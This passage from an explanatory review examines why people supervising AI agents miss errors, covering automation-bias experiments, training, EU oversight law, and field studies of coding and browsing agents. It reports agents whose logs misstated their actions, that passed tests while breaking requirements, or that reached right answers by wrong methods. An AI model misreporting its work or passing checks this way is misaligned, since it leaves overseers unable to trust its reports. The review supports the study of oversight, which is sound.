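ChatGPT 3.5, Llama-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and their particular failures are out of date. Today's leading models wouldn't get a fifth of those school problems wrong. The findings about how people guess where a model will fail should hold for longer than the findings about how often those guesses are wrong. Checking the hard steps first will work well if newer agents have stopped failing on easy ones, but it will work no better than a random check if their remaining errors are scattered across easy and hard steps.

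The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes research in which models' estimates of task difficulty agreed more with one another than with human data. Even GPT-5 couldn't reliably predict which tasks it would fail. This suggests that a manager shouldn't rely on asking the agent which steps to check. The research concerns models' judgements of difficulty, so it doesn't show where newer models go wrong.

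Supervisors also have fewer errors to learn from when an agent is better. A manager who later learned where the errors were could see a pattern after reviewing one budget with 20 errors. Collecting 20 errors from an agent that makes one in each weekly budget would take nearly five months, and the firm might have replaced the model by then.

People may project their own preferences onto an AI regardless of which model it is. He and colleagues point out that when people with different preferences all expect the same AI to choose as they would, most of them must be wrong, however good the AI is. An agent with a lot of information about its user could reduce the problem, but it would still lack whatever the user hadn't told it.

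### Working out what an AI doesn't know

The evidence so far suggests that thinking of an AI as a human often misleads people, but one study is evidence against this. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI. Help from GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, raised it by 23. People who were good at *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others know, believe or want, did better than others when they worked with an AI, but not when they worked alone.

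This is a correlation, and people who are good at theory of mind may have other advantages, such as writing clearer instructions. General intelligence is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped them when they worked alone too. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's responses varied with how much a person took its perspective from moment to moment, which makes fixed differences between people a less likely explanation. But people may also explain themselves better on problems they understand.

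The finding can be reconciled with the evidence on projection, because people can think of an agent as human in some sense without confusing it with themselves. Taking another's perspective well means noticing where it differs from one's own. A manager who does this will realise that the agent has no access to the news that a department closed last week, and will pass it on. A manager who projects will assume that the agent already knows, as everyone in the office does.

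Riedl and Weidmann measured how well people solved problems with an AI, not how well they checked its work. Telling the agent about the closed department prevents an error, which is a different task from finding one in a finished draft. Knowing what the agent wasn't told might still help a manager find errors, because it gives them a good idea of which lines to check.

### Errors of aim and errors of execution

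A human model's usefulness probably depends on the kind of error. In an *error of aim*, the agent tries to do something the manager didn't want, such as emptying the contingency fund to keep the budget under its ceiling. In an *error of execution*, it tries to do the right thing but gets it wrong, for example by adding up the travel claims incorrectly.

A manager who takes the intentional stance assumes that the AI agent will behave sensibly, which could help them foresee the empty fund but not the wrong sum. To find wrong sums, they would do better to recalculate every total with a spreadsheet or check a random sample of steps.

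Thinking about causes also helps a manager correct errors of aim. Suppose the agent should have applied a pay rise only to permanent staff but also applied it to temporary staff, making 12 of the budget's 100 lines wrong. A manager who checks ten lines at random has a 74% chance of seeing at least one of the 12. If seeing one is always enough for them to recognise the misreading, they can then correct all 12, so they fix about 9 on average. If the 12 errors were unrelated slips, a manager who checked ten lines would fix only 1.2 on average.

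Recognising the misreading is the difficult part, because the arithmetic on each line is correct and recalculating it won't reveal anything. The manager has to ask what the agent was trying to do and compare that with what the firm wanted.

The evidence that thinking of an AI as a person misleads people about what it can do is stronger than the evidence that it helps them predict its goals. In the experiments with mathematics problems and test questions, people were often wrong about what an AI could do. They also predicted its preferences badly in the experiments with economic decisions, where thinking of it as a person might have worked better. They seem to have inferred the AI's goals from their own. A manager who asks "What would I have meant by that instruction?" risks the same mistake. It would be safer to ask what the agent's instructions literally require and what its training rewarded.

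An experiment could test this by giving reviewers a draft in which the agent misread one instruction and made several unrelated slips. Half the reviewers would write down what the agent seemed to be trying to do before looking for errors. If the distinction is right, they should be more likely than the other reviewers to find the misreading, but no more likely to find the slips.

A manager can't always tell from a wrong figure what kind of error produced it. An out-of-date headcount could mean that the agent treated last year's number as good enough, or that it opened the right file and copied the wrong row. A log of the files the agent opened would help the manager decide what to check next. If the agent never opened the headcount file, it may have reused old figures elsewhere too, whereas a copying slip is much weaker evidence of problems in the rest of the budget.

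## Studies of training and warnings for people who monitor machines

A log of the files an agent opened helps a manager only if the manager reads it. Psychologists have studied for decades why people who monitor automatic systems fail to look at information in front of them. Their early work used simulated flights, professional pilots and control rooms. The machines in these experiments didn't chat or have personalities, so the results are little evidence about anthropomorphism itself. But several of the experiments tested whether telling people something makes them check more, as the finance manager's firm expects.

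### Wrong outputs and missing ones

These researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong output instead of checking other information, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine didn't report it. For example, a manager makes a commission error if the budget agent gives the headcount as 412 and the manager approves this although the personnel file in the same folder lists 398 people. The manager makes an omission error if the agent flags three unusual lines and the manager reads those three but misses a fourth that the agent should have flagged.

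In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people make each kind of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail, and that the gauges and map were always right.

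| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. On these figures, the aid would stop helping if it failed on about one event in five and students kept relying on it just as much.

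The students believed the warning. Only three of the 40 with the aid described it as completely reliable, and on average the group thought it reported about 81% of events, when it actually reported 94%. The firm expects users who think less of the agent to check it more closely, but these students underestimated the aid and still made errors by following it.

The aid was also just a box of text in the corner of a screen. Skitka didn't ask whether the students attributed a mind to it, but probably few did. If people follow two-thirds of the wrong instructions from such an aid, persuading the finance manager that the agent is only a machine may leave most of the problem unsolved.

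### Explaining the errors to trainees

Skitka then tested whether different training would help. In the same simulation, 144 students worked with the aid, some alone and some in pairs. The normal training told them that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. A second version told them that they must. A third also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error and told the students how to avoid them.

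Students given normal training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, and those told about the errors followed 2.59. The last group made about a third fewer commission errors than the group with normal training, but still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. No kind of training reliably changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the groups.

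The firm might conclude that it should explain the errors instead of just ordering people to check. Skitka reports that the explanation worked significantly better than the order, but this difference looks less secure than the one between the explanation and normal training. In a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, with 32 crews for each kind of training, the gap with normal training is three standard errors. The gap with the order is only one and a half, below the usual minimum of about two for statistical significance.

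Skitka doesn't report whether the trained students also ignored more of the aid's correct instructions, so greater suspicion of the aid could explain some of the improvement. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the gauges were always right and a student who looked at them would know which instructions to follow.

The explanation reduced only commission errors, probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check at a particular moment. When the aid is silent, they have to keep checking the gauges unprompted while the joystick takes most of their attention. Similarly, the finance manager can check each figure in the draft, but nothing on the page shows that the agent left out a department.

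Two other measures had no detectable effect on either kind of error. One was the word "Verify", which half of the crews saw next to every instruction from the aid. The other was adding a second crew member, and that result is discouraging for a firm that relies on a second reviewer. However, the second student was also busy with multiplication problems and watched the same screen at the same time as the first. Someone who reviews a budget the next day, without knowing what the first reviewer thought of it, might do better.

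### Feeling accountable and being held accountable

In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). This finding resembles the accountability explanation for the results with AI employees and has the same weakness, because students answered the question about responsibility after they had finished.

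*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an experiment that varied whether professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays were held accountable. Holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found fewer errors among students whom they held accountable, so imposed accountability can reduce errors, but a firm can't assume that a line in a job description will create accountability.

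The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing information they had expected but that wasn't there. This is a problem for any firm that asks managers to confirm they checked a draft, because a manager who expected the headcount to match could sincerely remember that it did.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Skitka's students only heard about failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures works better. In their study, 24 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the others.

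In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly. It then missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Training | Missed the tenth fault | Missed the thirteenth fault | Accepted the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 80% | 22% | About 74% |
| Warning and experience of missed faults | 18% | 18% | About 74% |

The groups were tiny. The first column compares roughly eight people out of ten with two out of eleven, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Students who had seen the aid miss faults also looked up more information while it was silent, about 19 items a minute compared with 14.

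By the thirteenth fault, the students who had only heard the warning were doing about as well as the others. They too had seen the aid miss a fault, and that one experience seems to have closed a gap that the warning hadn't. The finance manager rarely gets this experience on the job, but training can provide it where a missed fault does no harm.

Experiencing missed faults in training did not reduce commission errors, however. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found that they looked no harder than others while the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so Bahner and colleagues recommend showing trainees failures of every main function. That is manageable for an aid that raises alarms and makes diagnoses,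 but harder for an AI agent that looks up figures, calculates, writes commentary and emails suppliers. The firm may also have to revise the set of failures it shows trainees whenever it changes the model.

People who check more can still miss an error. When diagnosing earlier faults, students who went on to reject the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong immediately beforehand. A firm that judged its managers by which files they opened would count managers who did the same as careful.

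Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Each of the two training experiments reduced one kind of error, so this conclusion is fair only if "prevented" means "eliminated" rather than "reduced". They also found that people monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this. A firm with six budgets waiting for one manager might gain more from spreading the work out than from another training session.

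### AI-literacy training

The modern counterpart of these courses is AI-literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work and where they go wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say that even skilled professionals accept plausible mistakes, partly because they are poorly taught about where systems are overconfident or error-prone. They also regard human-like language as the most fundamental feature of language models that encourages over-reliance.

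Such training could therefore improve checking in two ways. It might make people see less of a mind in the AI, which is how the firm's advice is supposed to work. Or it might teach them which mistakes to look for, whatever they think about its mind. Evidence for the first route would have to show that people's checking changed along with how much of a mind they saw in the AI.

Teaching has made people more careful in some studies, but none so far shows that it did so by changing their beliefs about machines' minds. The pilot and control-room experiments measured checking or errors but not mind attribution. Chen and colleagues' short video about how language models work made people react more strongly to contradictions, but didn't detectably change how much of a mind they attributed to the models. The students who spent a week programming Alexa came to think it more intelligent and no less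 human-like.

If a course includes examples of failures, it could change both how much trainees anthropomorphise an agent and how they oversee it without showing that the first change caused the second. A trainee who watches an agent invent a headcount may come to attribute less of a mind to it and, separately, learn to check headcounts. The firm could then drop the part about minds without making oversight worse.

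Training people to catch a language model's mistakes may also be harder than training them on a spacecraft simulator. The students on the simulator could look up readings that would expose a wrong diagnosis. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out that language models state invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. Trainees who had seen an agent invent a headcount would know that it can happen, but they would still need a source to check later figures against, because an invented figure would look just like a correct one.

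Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as commission errors, in which people accept a wrong answer. The quizzes about Port Royal and medical questions, for example, gave people an answer to accept or reject, so they couldn't measure whether anyone would notice something missing. An agent creates many more opportunities for omission errors, such as failing to notice that it emailed a supplier without mentioning it. Training that reduced commission errors on a quiz might not reduce omission errors, just as Skitka's explanation didn't.

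For the budget agent, the older experiments suggest training managers on old drafts with planted errors and then telling them which errors they missed. The drafts should include a wrong figure, a department the agent left out and an action it didn't report, since practice on one of these may not help with the others.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A firm can also require managers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The finance manager could write down the expected headcount before opening the draft. If the agent gives a different number, the manager then has to explain the difference rather than simply approve the draft.

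Skitka's first experiment gives some reason to expect writing down the headcount to help, because students without the aid handled nearly all of the events on which the aid failed. They had no instruction to follow, so they had to look at the gauges. Writing down the headcount briefly puts the manager in the same position, whatever the manager believes about the agent.

People can still abandon a judgement they have made. In Colombatto and colleagues' quiz, everyone answered before seeing ChatGPT's advice, but they switched more than half the time when it contradicted them. No group saw the advice first, so the result doesn't show whether answering first made people more independent. Switching is also sensible when the AI is more likely to be right. A prior judgement is most useful where the manager has good information of their own, as with the headcount, and least useful for a forecast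 they couldn't make without the agent.

The method could in principle reduce omission errors too. If the manager lists the departments and major costs before reading the draft, they can check the draft against the list and see what the agent left out.

Estimating all 100 lines of a budget beforehand would mean doing most of the budget again, so managers would have time to do this only for a few large inputs. Some would also write down a careless guess to get past the form. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less inclined to think hard are more likely to over-rely on AI, and these people would presumably put the least effort into the guess.

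### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, and also to understand a system's capacities and limitations well enough to detect anomalies, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

The awareness requirement is closer to Skitka's explanation of the two errors than to the firm's reminder, because it concerns the overseer's habits rather than the nature of the machine. Her results partly support it, since students who learned about the tendency made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. The awareness requirement mentions only reliance on what a system produces, so the requirement about anomalies has to cover noticing what the system failed to produce.

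These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the December 2027 rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that drafts departmental budgets probably isn't high-risk in any case.

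One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management, so it is still unclear what a provider must do to enable awareness, or how anyone would verify it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests can't easily address. An inspector can confirm that a warning appears on the screen, but that doesn't show that the warning works. Skitka's students were shown the word "Verify" with every instruction, and it made no difference to what they did.

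This strengthens Laux and Ruschemeier's doubt about whether the law should require only awareness. Gaube and colleagues observe that catching errors also depends on how detectable the errors are and whether the overseer can act on them effectively. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Inspectors could test a provider's measures by planting both kinds of error in a system's output and counting how many its overseers catch with and without those measures. If the provider's warnings made no difference, it would then have to give overseers better information, more time or real power to stop the system.

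## Observations of people supervising AI agents

A few researchers have planted errors in the work of AI agents and counted how many of the errors people caught. Others have interviewed people who supervise agents or analysed records of how people use them. Most of the people in these studies were writing software, but their work is closer to the finance manager's than answering a quiz or flying a simulated aircraft is.

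### More to check than anyone can read

Participants in the Theta quiz judged one answer of about 100 words at a time, but an agent produces far more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four prompts, so a user who wanted to follow everything would have to read nearly 10,000 words. Users with expert knowledge of the task, who are best able to spot mistakes, had the most to read, at about 3,200 words per prompt compared with about 600 for novices.

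Reading AI agents' full logs may not be enough to oversee them. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Even with such a log, users often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its strategy, because the information they need is scattered among plans, messages and records of actions.

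An agent's log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. During one food order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. In another task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

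The researchers then designed a clearer record that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with this record, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. In the earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

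Experienced users seem to know that they miss things. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 users about them. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, though, and people may rate a failure as severe partly because it is hard to notice.

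### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured what people miss when supervising a coding agent. They gave 36 people who knew the programming language Python six short tasks, such as adding up members' charges. In each, participants had the agent write one function and could hand it in only after it passed some automatic checks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

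Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously between tasks, but confidence hardly did:

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
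| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Combine duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

When people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. Gaze and heart rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures.

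Few people missed a defect because they hadn't checked at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the automatic checks. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| What the person did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
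| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, people never saw the evidence that would have revealed the problem. To find the refund defect by testing, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the total was zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible, but it would not have revealed the defect. The finance manager has the same problem, because adding up a column again can't show that the agent didn't deduct a supplier's credit note.

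Knowledge of the work seems to help people fix silent defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but they appeared to choose better tests and understand the results better. This fits the older finding that people learn from seeing an aid fail. But every participant got the feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", and a supervisor at work would have less reason to suspect one.

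Any such alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference needs replication.

### Shortcuts of experienced developers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that prolonged use of agents gradually reduces the attention and skill that oversight requires. It is a position paper, and some of its most direct evidence comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the three works aren't independent confirmation of one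 another.

The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results afterwards, many assumed it had followed its plan, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, decided the lines "looked legit", and released it.

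The silent defects show what can go wrong with relying on tests. Relying on the plan can also fail, because the agent might carry out a correct plan wrongly. For example, the budget agent's plan might correctly include "use the current headcount", but the agent might then open last year's file.

People may trust the plan because they anthropomorphise the agent and expect it, like a colleague, to do what they agreed. But one developer who put great effort into written plans wanted tasks that the model could "blindly follow", which sounds more like a description of a machine. A manager may trust the plan because they think of the agent as software, so the firm's reminder could leave their reliance on the plan unchanged or even increase it.

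Another developer said that new code for an old, complicated system sometimes needs to be reviewed "more stringently than if it was a person" who had written it. The developer was explaining how risky it is to change such a system. Stricter review is what people who advise against anthropomorphising agents would hope for, but a single remark can't show that seeing the agent as different from a person caused it.

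Mitchell and colleagues list several biases that weaken oversight, including automation bias, complacency and *anchoring*, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming one's own. They don't list anthropomorphism, but they cite an argument that chatbots' agreeable tone discourages independent judgement. The omission is only weak evidence that anthropomorphism doesn't matter, because most of the research they reviewed hadn't looked for such an effect.

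### The right number by the wrong method

Passi and Singh base much of their argument on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer was close enough to pass. The researchers discovered the substitution only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

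A budget agent could similarly estimate every department's travel costs from one department's receipts. If the total were about right this year, a manager who checked only the total would approve the method along with it, and the same method might give a badly wrong total next year.

The lead researcher had a quick way to check a different task, in which an agent classified the movements of a fly's legs. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check depended on knowing how flies walk, and it could miss an error in which every label was off by one video frame, because the curves would still look normal.

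Passi and Singh think effective oversight requires people to know what a system can do, see what it did, control it and intervene in time. They complain that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention, with pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect what users need to know and see. The manager learns a little about the agent from the firm's reminder, but it wouldn't have helped anyone notice the substituted fly.

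### Approvals and interruptions

Records from deployed agents show that people supervise them differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

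Anthropic interprets the rates to mean that people stop approving every step and learn to step in when something goes wrong. That may be so, but the rates don't measure how many problems people failed to notice. Users who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

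Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

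Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces human approval. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no projects of their own to lose, so people may do better at work. The decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

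Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Users presumably hold the same view of whether the agent is a person in both cases, so something else must explain most of the gap. Part of the reason may be that plans give people more to disagree with. Still, a manager might think more carefully if an agent asked once, "Should I base travel on last year's figures?" than if it asked for approval of 100 separate budget lines.

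### When checking isn't worth the effort

People may also check less because checking costs them more than it gains them, which requires no bias of any kind. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides rationally whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. With simpler symbols, the worker's net gain from checking is:

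e × (V × w − R) × f − C

Here *e* is the chance that the AI got the task wrong, and *V* is what the worker gains from a right result instead of a wrong one. Checking costs *C* and finds an error with probability *f*. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task at a cost of *R* and get it right with probability *w*.

Suppose the budget agent makes a serious error in one budget in five. The manager values a correct budget at 200 minutes of their own time. Checking a budget takes 20 minutes and finds half of the errors. Redoing a budget takes the manager 80 minutes and always corrects it. On average, a check gives the manager 0.2 × (200 − 80) × 0.5 − 20 = −8 minutes, a loss, so the manager has a good reason to sign without checking. But if a correct budget is worth the equivalent of 680 minutes to the firm, the same check gains the firm 40 minutes. With these numbers, checking benefits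 the firm when the error rate is above about 7%, but benefits the manager only when it is above about 33%.

A small difference in skill can determine whether a manager checks the work at all. At an error rate of 30%, a manager who would find 60% of errors gains slightly from checking and so does it, while one who would find 50% would lose slightly, so doesn't check and catches none. In the full model, workers can also choose how hard to check, or do the task by hand instead, but Huang and colleagues still find abrupt switches between these ways of working. They also show that AI can make some workers less valuable to their employer even when it makes the tasks more likely to succeed.

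Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a firm pays a manager a bonus for each error found in an AI agent's budgets, and each check takes 20 minutes and catches half of the errors. If one budget in five has an error, the manager earns the bonus once in ten checks on average, so the bonus must be worth at least 200 minutes of the manager's time. If only one budget in 50 has an error, it must be worth at least 2,000 minutes. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may sensibly prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose weaknesses are predictable enough for people to know where to look.

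An older field experiment supports the prediction that people try less hard with better AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some with recommendations from an algorithm. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert. The recruiters may have been rationally saving effort, or they may have shown the complacency that psychologists found in people who monitor machines.

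The time and effort of checking don't fully explain why people missed the silent defects. Someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should have some doubt about the result, but most people who missed a defect had very little, and they had usually made an effort. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, so saving time and effort probably played a part, but many seem to have thought they had checked enough.

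### Where anthropomorphism could come in

None of these studies of agents measured mind attribution, and the models of the time and effort that checking takes don't include it. Together they give good reason to think that people would miss many errors even if nobody saw agents as persons. They can't show that seeing an agent as a person is harmless, because nobody compared people who saw agents that way with people who didn't.

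Anthropomorphism might affect oversight by changing whether checking seems worth the time. The manager doesn't know the agent's real error rate and has to act on an estimate. In the example above, a manager who expects errors in 40% of budgets would expect checking to save 4 minutes more than it takes. If thinking of the agent as a conscientious colleague lowers that estimate to 20%, the manager would expect checking to take 8 minutes more than it saves, and would stop. Thinking of the agent as reliable software could have the same effect.

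Some of the behaviour that Dissanayake and colleagues observed fits both interpretations. People who asked the agent to check its own code may have expected it to admit a mistake, as an honest colleague would, or they may have asked because the request took five seconds to type.

The breakdown of the misses also gives a rough idea of how much a successful reminder could achieve. In 29 of the 43 cases, people ran only the automatic checks or added general ones. Greater wariness might have led them to look further, but they would still have had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund. In the other 14, people had already tested for a specific problem and needed a better idea of what to test, a better understanding of the result or the skill to repair the code.
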